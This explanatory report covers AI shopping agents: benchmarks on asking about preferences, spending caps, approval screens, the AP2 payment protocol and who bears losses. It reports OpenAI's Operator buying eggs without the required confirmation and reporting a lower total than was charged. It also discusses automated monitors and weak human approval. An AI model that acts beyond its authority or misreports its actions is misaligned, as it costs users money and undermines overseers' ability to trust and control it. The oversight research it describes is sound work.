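On this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 94.3% with the full list of preferences to 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the five models scored above 56% on clothes, films or books. Part of the difficulty comes from questions that shoppers can't answer. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when shoppers could answer any question, but only 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features.

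The agents did little to help shoppers form preferences. They asked questions and showed products, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. For instance, when a shopper wanted a film with a strong female lead, the model asked how strict that requirement was. The agents' descriptions of example products were also often incomplete. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

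Some of the drop in CoShop is probably artificial. Saracay and colleagues sorted features into the three groups using statistics on what each person had bought or rated. As a result, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could say which author they wanted, though real readers often name favourite authors unprompted. In other ways the simulated shoppers are easier to help than real ones, because a single example or explanation is always enough and they never change their minds.

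*ACCORD* (2026) found a similar weakness with preferences that form only when the agent mentions a feature. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes may want them after learning they exist. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 80% on ordinary preferences it could uncover by asking, but only 23% on the kind that form only after a mention. The second figure is less certain because the 100 shopping tasks contained only about 35 such preferences.

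An agent can avoid the problem by showing the user concrete options. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking questions. The study used simulated travellers whose requests were stricter than their real preferences. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept a 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper. Gemini 3.6 Flash could get up to ten reactions from the traveller before rewriting the request, and a separate planner then chose a trip based on the new version.

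The traveller would have accepted the final plan in 22% of cases when the model asked about preferences, and in 35% when it showed plans that broke the original request. The rewritten requests also matched the full set of acceptable plans better, by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. For the Melbourne trip, this suggests that an agent should show the traveller flights A and B instead of asking "Do you mind layovers?"

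### Better models ask fewer needless questions

Showing options still takes up the user's time. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measures an agent's burden on the user as the number of questions it asks that the task did not require.

The benchmark has 192 booking situations, from flights and restaurants to phone plans. Each has a control version and nine variants that each change one thing, such as adding a countdown timer or an outdated note about the user. In the control, the agent's notes contain the preference it needs, so asking about it counts as burden. In one variant, the note instead describes the user as undecided and includes "Ask me before you book one", so the agent needs to ask the same question. Everything else is identical, so comparing the two versions shows whether an agent asks only when it should.

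To succeed, an agent must make the right booking, reveal no unnecessary personal details, get consent where the user wants to give it, stay within its spending authority and report truthfully. Success rates across 17 open-weight models ranged from 2% to 82%. The table shows five of them, along with three simple rule-based programs.

| Agent | Success | Required questions asked | Needless questions per task |
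|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 82% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 70% | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 66% | 2.44 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28% | 25% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 12% | 23% | 2.84 |
| Program that asks only what is required | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 100% | 2.12 |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 0% | 0 |

In general, more successful models asked fewer needless questions. The rank correlation between success and burden was −0.67, on a scale where −1 means one ranking exactly reverses the other. Part of this correlation came from small models that got stuck and repeated questions. For example, about two thirds of Qwen3.5 2B's needless questions were repeats. When Liu counted repeated questions only once, the correlation weakened to −0.56.

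So an agent can be reliable without constantly questioning the user. But an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily good, because gpt-oss-20B asked almost no needless questions and also failed to ask three quarters of the necessary ones.

The program that never asks beat 15 of the 17 models. Most models often chose the wrong option even when the notes contained everything they needed, which is a more basic problem than not knowing when to ask. In the control version, the models chose the cheapest option in 14% of attempts even though the notes ruled it out.

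Even when the note told the models to ask before booking, they did so in only 46% of cases. Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall, asked in just 42%. When Liu gave two models a general instruction to ask when unsure, their success rose by three or four points, too little to rule out chance.

These results may understate what current commercial agents can do. Liu tested only open-weight models, and switched off extended reasoning or kept it low so that all the models answered in the same format. The tasks also state the user's rules explicitly, so the benchmark measures whether agents follow rules about asking more than whether they can work out when they need to ask.

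### Asking before or after the search

An agent that asks before searching can avoid looking for the wrong thing. If it searches first, it can ask about the differences that matter among the options it finds. For example, asking about layovers is useless if every suitable flight is nonstop, and the agent may not know that until it has searched.

*EComAgentBench* contains 662 shopping tasks in which the agent can learn some requirements only by asking. The seven models tested fell into two groups. The OpenAI models usually asked early. GPT-5.4, for example, asked an average of 3.8 questions per task and at least one in every task, typically starting after 6% of its steps. Claude Opus 4.6 searched more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 but asked an average of only 0.3 questions. When it did ask, its first question typically came about halfway through.

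| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| Right product chosen | 47.0% | 57.1% |
| Requirements in the request met | 88.1% | 80.6% |
| Requirements in the profile met | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Requirements revealed only by asking met | 70.9% | 68.6% |

Neither approach was clearly better at meeting the hidden requirements. All seven models met fewer of these than of the requirements stated in the request. Almost all of the models read the shopper's profile, so their trouble with it was mostly in using what they had read.

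However, the last row is a weak test of asking. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the shopper a question in at most about a fifth of tasks, yet it met 68.6% of the requirements that shoppers revealed only when asked. It must have met most of them without knowing about them. In one published example, the shopper wants a wireless charger with a USB connection and an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, but mentions those two requirements only if asked. Many chargers meet both, so an agent could easily satisfy this shopper by accident.

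Real customers' hidden requirements will sometimes be just as ordinary, and an agent can then rely on a good default. Requirements that few products meet are harder, such as the need for a charger that works through an unusually thick phone case. A benchmark that gave these more weight would better test whether early or late questions work better.

### Visa's test of 22 agents

In a more recent test, Visa (2026) gave 22 models from 12 developers, including some that people now use for shopping, 15 tasks such as buying a television or a laptop. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the shoppers were also AI agents and volunteered only part of what they needed. In one of the television tasks, the shopper mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a store membership, but leaves out the budget, the games console and the need to play family videos in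 a particular format. To pass, the tested agent had to discover every requirement and then make the right purchase, or buy nothing if no product was suitable.

The agents passed 57.2% of attempts. The best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. According to Roberts, a Gemini agent and a Muse agent tied for first place, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and the best-placed OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. Each model made 45 attempts, so the leaders passed three more than the Claude agent (37 versus 34), a gap that could easily be luck.

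The five models that discovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of attempts, compared with 44.4% for the five that discovered the fewest. This is limited evidence that better questions lead to better purchases, because an agent that missed a requirement failed automatically, even if it chose the right television. More capable models may also be better at both asking and choosing.

In 54% of failed attempts, or about 23% of all attempts, the agent still bought something. Some of these purchases may have suited the shopper, since an agent could fail for not asking enough. But in each case the agent lacked good reason to believe the purchase was right.

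The agents were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time. If an agent passed a task on its first attempt, the chance that it would also pass the next two was therefore only about 60% (34.2/57.2), so a user can't conclude from one good purchase that an agent is reliable.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells payment services for AI shopping. Visa reports that, in a survey it commissioned, 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments for them, rising to 61% when Visa secures the transaction. A study showing that trust is a problem supports that sales message. But the failures in the benchmark are in choosing products, which more secure payments would not improve. Visa has also put replays of the attempts online, so outsiders can check at least some of the results.

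### What simulated users leave out

In all of these benchmarks, a program or a language model plays the user. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations and know the right answer in each, but it removes much of what makes questions difficult in practice.

In Liu's benchmark, the simulated user always answers correctly. A real traveller might say "I don't mind layovers" while picturing three hours in an airport. Suppose such answers are right 90% of the time and the agent starts out 70% sure that the traveller minds. After hearing "I don't mind", it should still put the probability that they do at

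0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%.

That is above 8.7%, the level below which B becomes the better choice, so the agent should buy A whatever the traveller says. The question was worth $18 with a perfect answer but is now worth nothing. It would have value only if the answer were right more than 96% of the time. "Would you wait 23 more hours to save $60?" is more likely to get an answer that reliable than "Do you mind layovers?"

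Simulated users also never get tired or annoyed. The program that always asked in Liu's benchmark had a perfect record, but a real person who faced two needless questions in every task might soon start approving things unread or stop using the agent. The burden of a question therefore probably depends on how many came before it, but Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to each one.

Other simplifications make the agent's job harder than in real life. Ning and colleagues told their simulated user to answer the agent's questions and volunteer nothing. A real user who is asked for travel dates might add, "And nothing overnight, I'm bringing my mother." People also object to options they dislike, so an agent that describes flight B clearly may learn about the layover problem without asking.

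Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated traveller with people. Twenty participants read descriptions of travellers and chose between two plans on each traveller's behalf. Most participants agreed with the simulation in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they were split in the other. Individual choices matched the simulation 76% of the time. The simulation therefore captured what most people thought such a traveller would want, but the participants were not choosing trips for themselves.

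## How spending limits, approvals and returns contain mistakes

Even an agent that asks good questions will sometimes buy the wrong thing, so its freedom to act should depend on how much a mistake would cost as well as how likely one is.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $300 coat that has a 10% chance of being the wrong one. If the shop accepts returns and sending the coat back costs the user $15 in postage and trouble, the expected loss is $1.50. If the shop refuses returns and a wrong coat is worth only $50 to the user, a mistake costs $250 and the expected loss is $25. If the user would pay $5 to avoid an interruption, the agent should buy the returnable coat without asking but ask before buying the nonreturnable one.

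| | Returnable coat | Nonreturnable coat |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $300 | $300 |
| Loss if it is wrong | $15 | $250 |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance of error | $1.50 | $25 |
| Chance of error above which asking pays | 33% | 2% |

The last row is the $5 cost of interrupting the user divided by the loss, assuming the user's answer settles the matter. Both coats have the same price, but the agent needs to be far surer when the user can't undo the purchase.

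The $1.50 estimate also depends on the user sending every wrong coat back. Some people put it off until the return period has ended. If users miss the deadline for more than about 15% of wrong coats, the expected loss on the returnable coat rises above $5, and the agent should ask about that one too. An agent could reduce missed returns by arranging the return itself, or at least by reminding the user before the deadline.

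### Paying more for a refundable option

An agent that knows the return terms and its own chance of error can work out how much extra a refundable option is worth. If it can't reach the user, choosing the returnable coat cuts the expected loss from $25 to $1.50, so it is worth paying up to $23.50 more. If the user is available, the agent can avoid the mistake by asking a question, which costs $5, so the right to return the coat is worth only $3.50 extra. Refundable options are therefore most useful when the user is away or can't answer yet, perhaps because they need to try the coat on.

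A refund doesn't help if the user needed the item by a certain date. If a child's costume arrives in the wrong size the evening before a party, even generous return terms won't make it usable. The user also has to notice the mistake, and someone who never learns that a better coat was on sale won't return the one the agent bought. Shops might also start charging for returns if agents routinely sent back a tenth of what they bought.

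### Spending caps

A spending cap is the simplest safeguard. The user sets a limit, and the payment system blocks anything above it. Visa's payment tools for agents include such limits, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Because the payment system enforces the cap, it still works when the agent overestimates its own reliability or is manipulated by a seller.

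But price is a poor guide to what a mistake costs. A $200 per-purchase cap would block the returnable coat, which has an expected loss of $1.50, but allow a $190 nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day. It would allow ten such tickets unless the user had also set a total budget.

A cap can even rule out the only good option. In the Melbourne example, an agent with a $1,400 cap couldn't buy flight A at $1,450, which left only B and C, with layovers of 26 and 40 hours.

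### The eggs that Operator bought

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". According to his column, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler had logged in there so that Operator could search, which also gave it access to his saved credit card. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he learned from his card app that he had been charged for eggs.

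The eggs cost $13.19. Operator added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, and there were also delivery, service and bag charges. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the total as $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68.

Few people would set a cap low enough to stop a $31 grocery order. OpenAI's rule that Operator ask for confirmation before any purchase should have stopped it. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake. The company said it had begun to introduce stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask the user.

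Operator had access to Fowler's card, so only the agent's own compliance could keep a search from becoming a purchase. A safer design would deny the agent access to the card until the user approves an order. OpenAI's newer payment service, which requires a face or fingerprint scan for each purchase, appears to be closer to that design.

### How carefully people approve

With an approval threshold, the agent must ask the user before making any purchase above a certain price or expected loss. This prevents mistakes only if users look at what they are approving. The best evidence on whether they do comes from programming, where agents often ask permission to run commands.

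Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

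Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them less careful than people spending their own money, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

If shoppers caught wrong purchases at the same rate, 13.6%, an approval screen for the nonreturnable coat would prevent $3.40 of the $25 expected loss, which is less than the $5 cost of interrupting them. The screen would be worth showing only if shoppers caught at least one mistake in five.

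Asking users what they need may catch more mistakes than asking them to approve a purchase. A user can answer "Buy this coat for $300?" with one tap, but has to think about how they will use the coat to answer "Is it for rain or for cold?" Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

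A wrong purchase may be easier for a shopper to spot than a dangerous command is for a programmer, at least when something looks odd. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator reported an internet plan for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he checked and found the plan was $13 cheaper than his own.

Mistakes about unstated preferences usually look normal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people doing programming tasks, the agent's work was sometimes correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A confirmation screen that lists the fare and dates but not the layover would invite the same misplaced confidence.

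People review requests even less closely when they are in a hurry. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner admitted approving many requests with little scrutiny when a deadline was close. Several others said they skip the agent's explanations because they take too long to read.

Supervision still helps in some cases. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people watching an agent often stopped it when it did something unexpected, which helped them avoid manipulative pages they hadn't recognised as manipulative. But the approval screen appears after the agent has made most of the decisions. The same people were frustrated that Operator, which asked before placing orders, had already chosen among several valid options without consulting them.

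Agents make some decisions without showing them to the user. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, study browsing agents that may answer a website's cookie request without the user knowing there was a choice. A benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent never showed the user, including assumptions it made because the request was incomplete.

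An approval screen could list such assumptions, for example "I assumed that a 26-hour layover is acceptable." The traveller would be much more likely to object to that than to a fare and a flight number. Such a list wouldn't solve everything. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found across three user studies that an agent's built-in assumptions were difficult to manage and that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed.

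### How much freedom people grant

As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic research on Claude Code, which found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic describes this as growing trust, but some of it could be due to fatigue, or because users who never came to trust the agent stopped using it. An agent's good record with groceries is little evidence that it will buy flights well, so it makes sense for a shopper to grant it freedom separately for each kind of purchase.

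Anthropic's alternative to human approval is a second model that reviews each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance didn't decline over a session. A similar check on purchases could flag nonrefundable tickets or unusually large orders. However, Anthropic's check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems, which nearly everyone would agree deserve attention. A checker with no more information than the shopping agent couldn't detect that this traveller minds layovers.

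### What a signed authorisation records

If a purchase goes wrong, someone has to establish what the user allowed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to record this. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reports that Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, in April 2026, along with a new version that supports purchases made while the user is away. The alliance is now developing payment standards based on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard.

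AP2 uses digitally signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. For a purchase in the user's absence, the process in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* works roughly like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a set of conditions. In the documentation's example, these are one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, from one named shop, for at most $200, within an hour.
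2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the user the conditions. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the system signs the mandates.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop signs the order, and the agent signs a final pair of mandates for that order with its own key.
4. The shop checks the order against the conditions, and the payment companies check the amount and the recipient. They must reject the purchase if it breaks a condition or if their software doesn't recognise one.

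If Instacart and Fowler's card company had required such mandates, the agent could not have bought the eggs, because Fowler had signed nothing that allowed a purchase. AP2's designers assume that a language model may choose badly or fall for a seller's tricks, and rely on the signed conditions to limit the damage. In the sneaker example, the user can lose at most $200.

The signature proves what the user approved, but it doesn't reveal preferences they didn't state. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the mandates after working out what the user wants, but how it does this is outside the specification. Suppose the agent turns "the cheapest flight to Washington" into a list of three acceptable flights, A, B and C, with a limit of $1,500. The traveller signs, the agent buys C, and every check succeeds. The record would be the same whether the traveller was happy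 to wait 40 hours or had never thought about layovers.

AP2's standard conditions let a user restrict the shops, items, payment method, amount, total budget, frequency and dates, but none requires a right of return. The shop's signed order in the sneaker example does include "30-day returns". Developers can add new conditions, but a shop whose software doesn't recognise one has to refuse the order. A standard condition for returns would be useful, given how much they reduce the cost of a mistake.

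The first version of AP2, which Google has since replaced, included a table of possible disputes. In one, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order anyway, so the signed order shows the wrong shoes. In another, the agent buys something that breaks the user's signed conditions, and comparing the order with those conditions reveals the discrepancy. Flight C fits neither case, because the traveller never approved that ticket and it broke no condition.

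Shops can catch some of these cases. The same version describes a user who wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. If three kinds of seat would fit, the shop may ask the user to choose or may sell the cheapest. The current version still lets the shop call the user back. A shop has some reason to do so, since unhappy customers return things, but every extra question risks losing the sale.

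A signature is also little help in showing whether the seller delivered what it promised. Stone (2026) argues in *ADRP*, a draft proposal for settling disputes between agents, that valid cryptographic proof doesn't mean anyone has fulfilled the contract. Unstated preferences are even harder to establish because they were never in the contract. The employee in Anthropic's market experiment who received a second, identical snowboard had authorised his agent to spend $100, so a signed mandate might well have allowed that purchase too.

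### Holding back in unfamiliar cases

Sometimes the agent's best choice is to buy nothing and give the user a shortlist. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents must learn when to act alone and when to defer, an ability they call meta-rationality. The agent needs to estimate how much the current task differs from those it has handled well, and return the decision to the user when the difference exceeds some threshold.

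Suppose the user would choose the right coat but spend $20 worth of time doing so, and no quick question would settle the choice. If the coat is nonreturnable and a wrong purchase would lose $250, the agent should leave the choice to the user whenever its own chance of error is above 8% ($20 divided by $250), as it would be at 10%.

Unfamiliar cases can be hard to recognise. The flight with the baby looks new to an agent, but the first order after the coeliac diagnosis looks like any other. An agent that holds back whenever anything is unusual will also leave the new parents to compare flights themselves, just when they have the least time to do it. Waiting can also mean missing the purchase, since concert tickets sell out. Current agents seem more likely to act too readily than to hold back too often. In Visa's benchmark, they bought something in over half of their failed attempts.

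Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, regardless of how confident the model is. A shopping agent could similarly count returns and corrections. After two rejected grocery baskets in a row, for example, it could stop ordering until the user confirms what has changed. The user with coeliac disease would still receive two wrong baskets before the agent stopped.

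### Retesting after an update

An update can change what an agent buys in response to the same request, so the freedom a user gave one version may not suit the next. Before giving a new model access to a user's money, the provider could test it on that user's typical tasks without letting it pay, and compare its choices with purchases the user was happy with. If the new model picks a different coffee or a later flight, the provider can investigate or ask the user which they prefer.

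A short test will often miss changes in an agent's behavior. If an update changes 5% of an agent's choices, a test of 20 independent tasks has a 64% chance of including at least one changed choice (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 tasks. Agents' choices also vary between attempts without any update, so the provider would need to run the old model several times to measure normal variation.

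The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Repeating the 50 bookings in which the cheapest flight was also nonstop wouldn't show how much the new model would pay to avoid a stop. The test needs some invented cases that force a trade-off, and the user has to say which option they would choose.

Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's article on Claude Code compares it with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. By the time the article appeared on August 7, OpenAI had updated the feature under test, which could change the results, according to a footnote. A provider that updates its shopping agent every few weeks would have to repeat the 60 tasks each time, and few users would do that themselves.

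## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the Melbourne traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Washington and gets flight C, a nonrefundable ticket for $1,380 with a 40-hour layover. The agent followed the instruction, and the airline described the flight accurately. The traveller would pay $30 to avoid each hour of layover, so they are $1,040 worse off than with flight A. They bear that loss unless they can escape the contract, cancel the ticket, reverse the charge or get compensation from the agent's provider.

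### Whether the contract binds the user

The main US law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person saw the terms or knew what the programs did. The official comments treat the program as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. The contract for flight C therefore almost certainly binds the traveller.

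Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some input errors. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. But the section covers errors that an individual makes in dealing with the other side's program. The traveller's own program dealt with the airline, and it made no input error.

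For other errors, section 10 refers to the ordinary law of mistake. When only one side was mistaken, US courts usually release that side from the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. Some travelers knowingly buy tickets with long layovers to save money, so this airline had no reason to suspect a mistake.

In 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which leads to much the same result. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this attribution.

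Under article 8, an optional provision, the seller can't rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL explains in its guide to the law that article 8 applies even when a system works as designed, so it could cover a mistake about a preference. The traveller might meet the first condition, since few people who ask for a cheap flight expect to spend 40 hours in an airport. But they would not meet the second, because the airline didn't know what they expected.

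Article 8 would be more useful if an agent ordered 400 bags of coffee for a household that usually buys four from the same shop. A shop with that order history should probably have realised that something was wrong. Most orders that go against an unstated preference look ordinary, so the seller has no reason to investigate.

Courts can be reluctant to undo automated contracts. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency platform. The platform reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so and that the contracts were not void for mistake. To decide what the parties knew, the majority looked at what the programmers knew, because the programs always did the same thing in the same circumstances. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer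 can't predict each purchase.

### Whether the user can cancel

A user who is bound by the contract may still be able to cancel it. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return a purchase they regret, but the EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives them 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the goods back.

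| Online purchase | Legal right to cancel in the US | Legal right to cancel in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | None in general | 14 days from delivery |
| Made-to-measure coat | None in general | None |
| Fresh groceries | None in general | None |
| Hotel room for fixed dates | None in general | None |
| Flight | 24 hours in many cases | None |

The EU right suits unstated preferences because the user doesn't have to prove what they wanted or blame anyone. It also prevents an EU shop from selling an ordinary coat online to a consumer as nonreturnable. The $250 loss from the wrong coat in the last section's example would fall to the $15 cost of sending it back.

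Travel is the main gap. The directive excludes hotel rooms, car rental and leisure events booked for a specific date, because the business may struggle to fill a place that a customer gives up. It also leaves passenger transport outside the withdrawal rules, so a European traveller with flight C has to rely on the airline's own terms.

An American traveller may be better off. A US Department of Transportation rule has long required airlines to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let passengers cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking. The rule applies to tickets booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure. The traveller can still cancel flight C if the agent emails the itinerary and they read it that evening, but not if they first notice the layover when they pack.

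### Whether the user can reverse the charge

US payment law protects people much better against thieves than against their own agents. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Similarly, a debit card payment is unauthorised only if the person who started it had no actual authority. If the customer gave someone the card or login, that person's payments generally don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

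The traveller told the agent to buy a ticket, gave it the means to pay, and received a ticket, so the purchase doesn't look like theft. Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that a seller didn't deliver as agreed, but the airline will deliver the flight it sold.

Geoffrey Fowler, whose agent bought eggs when he had asked it only to find them, would have a stronger argument because he never authorised a purchase. But he had left the agent logged in to an account with his saved card, and a bank might argue that this gave the agent apparent authority. These laws also refer to payments by a "person", and it is unclear how that word applies to software. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky".

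A bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a banking conference discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated. Signed payment records could provide that evidence, but they would hurt the traveller's case by proving that the agent had permission to buy.

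In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The payment rules deal only with spending. Extending them to bad judgement would make card issuers insure shopping decisions, although they know less about the traveller's tastes than anyone else involved.

### What the provider owes the user

UNCITRAL's model law leaves claims between the user and the company that supplies the agent to other law. Such claims depend first on the contract between them, which usually favours the provider. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024, for example, offered its services "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $200 a month could in principle recover up to $2,400, so the cap would cover the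 traveller's loss. The bigger obstacle would be showing that OpenAI had broken any promise.

European consumer law limits such terms. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a digital service must do what the contract says and what consumers can reasonably expect. The directive can apply to a free agent if the user provides personal data in return. A traveller could argue that a reasonable booking agent would at least mention a 40-hour layover. If the argument succeeded, the directive's remedies would be a corrected service, a lower price for the agent or an end to the subscription. Compensation for the bad ticket would depend on national law.

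The traveller would also have trouble putting a figure on the loss. The agent's ticket cost $70 less than flight A, and the harm was 37 extra hours in an airport. Courts in England and the United States seldom award damages for inconvenience or disappointment after a broken contract, though there are exceptions, such as spoiled holidays.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The user with coeliac disease who falls ill after eating a wheat loaf might therefore have a claim if they could show that the agent was defective, but the traveller, who lost only money, would not.

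A company has a weaker defence when the agent belongs to the seller. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The traveller's agent, by contrast, said nothing untrue.

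### What regulators have said

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has dealt most directly with mistakes of this kind. Its report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) separates the risk that an agent isn't a "faithful servant" from the risk that even a faithful one makes errors. It describes an imaginary agent that switches a customer's suppliers, and the risks it lists include choices that don't reflect the customer's preferences. It suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions". Buying Flight C was within the customer's instructions, so of these two safeguards, only confirmation would have helped.

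The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. Under the guidance, a service that finds the cheapest matching deals must give accurate results that match the customer's criteria, and make clear how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. An agent that finds flight C could meet all of these requirements.

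The CMA also expects businesses to monitor complaints and fix problems quickly, and warns that a business which fails to do so may break the law. If a thousand travellers have already complained about extreme layovers, the provider can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. The regulator therefore has a way to act against a bad default, although this doesn't guarantee any one traveller a refund.

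The CMA and three other UK regulators, which work together through the DRCF, took up the subject again in the autumn. Their joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. On November 16, they published a letter to ministers with their expectations of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the four, has since said that agents need clear limits and described good and poor practice for firms, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

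Who pays remains unsettled. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" in June, and in November Roberts still described liability for rogue purchases as unclear.

### Making the user, the provider or the seller pay

There is a case for leaving the loss with users, who chose to delegate and know most about their own wishes. Doing so also lets sellers trust that an order is final. This rule works reasonably well when someone forgets to mention a funeral, but badly when people can't put a preference into words or haven't formed one, because making them pay doesn't help them give better instructions. It also gives the provider little reason to improve the agent if users don't notice its mistakes, and participants in Anthropic's market experiment seemed not to notice when a weaker model represented them.

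interface, a European think tank, argues that responsibility should shift to developers and other upstream companies as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. Its model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. But everyone can see that a self-driving car has hit a wall. Only the traveller knows whether they mind a long layover, and they have a reason to exaggerate once someone offers compensation.

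Suppose a provider must pay $250 for every wrong nonreturnable coat, and 10% of coats are wrong. Honest claims cost it an average of $25 per coat sold. If 5% of satisfied users also file false claims, the average rises to $36.25. The provider will pass this cost on to users, so those who give careful instructions will help pay for claims by those who don't.

Full liability could also lead agents to ask too many questions. A question about the returnable coat isn't worth interrupting the user, but a provider that pays for wrong coats and not for interruptions would still gain by having its agent ask.

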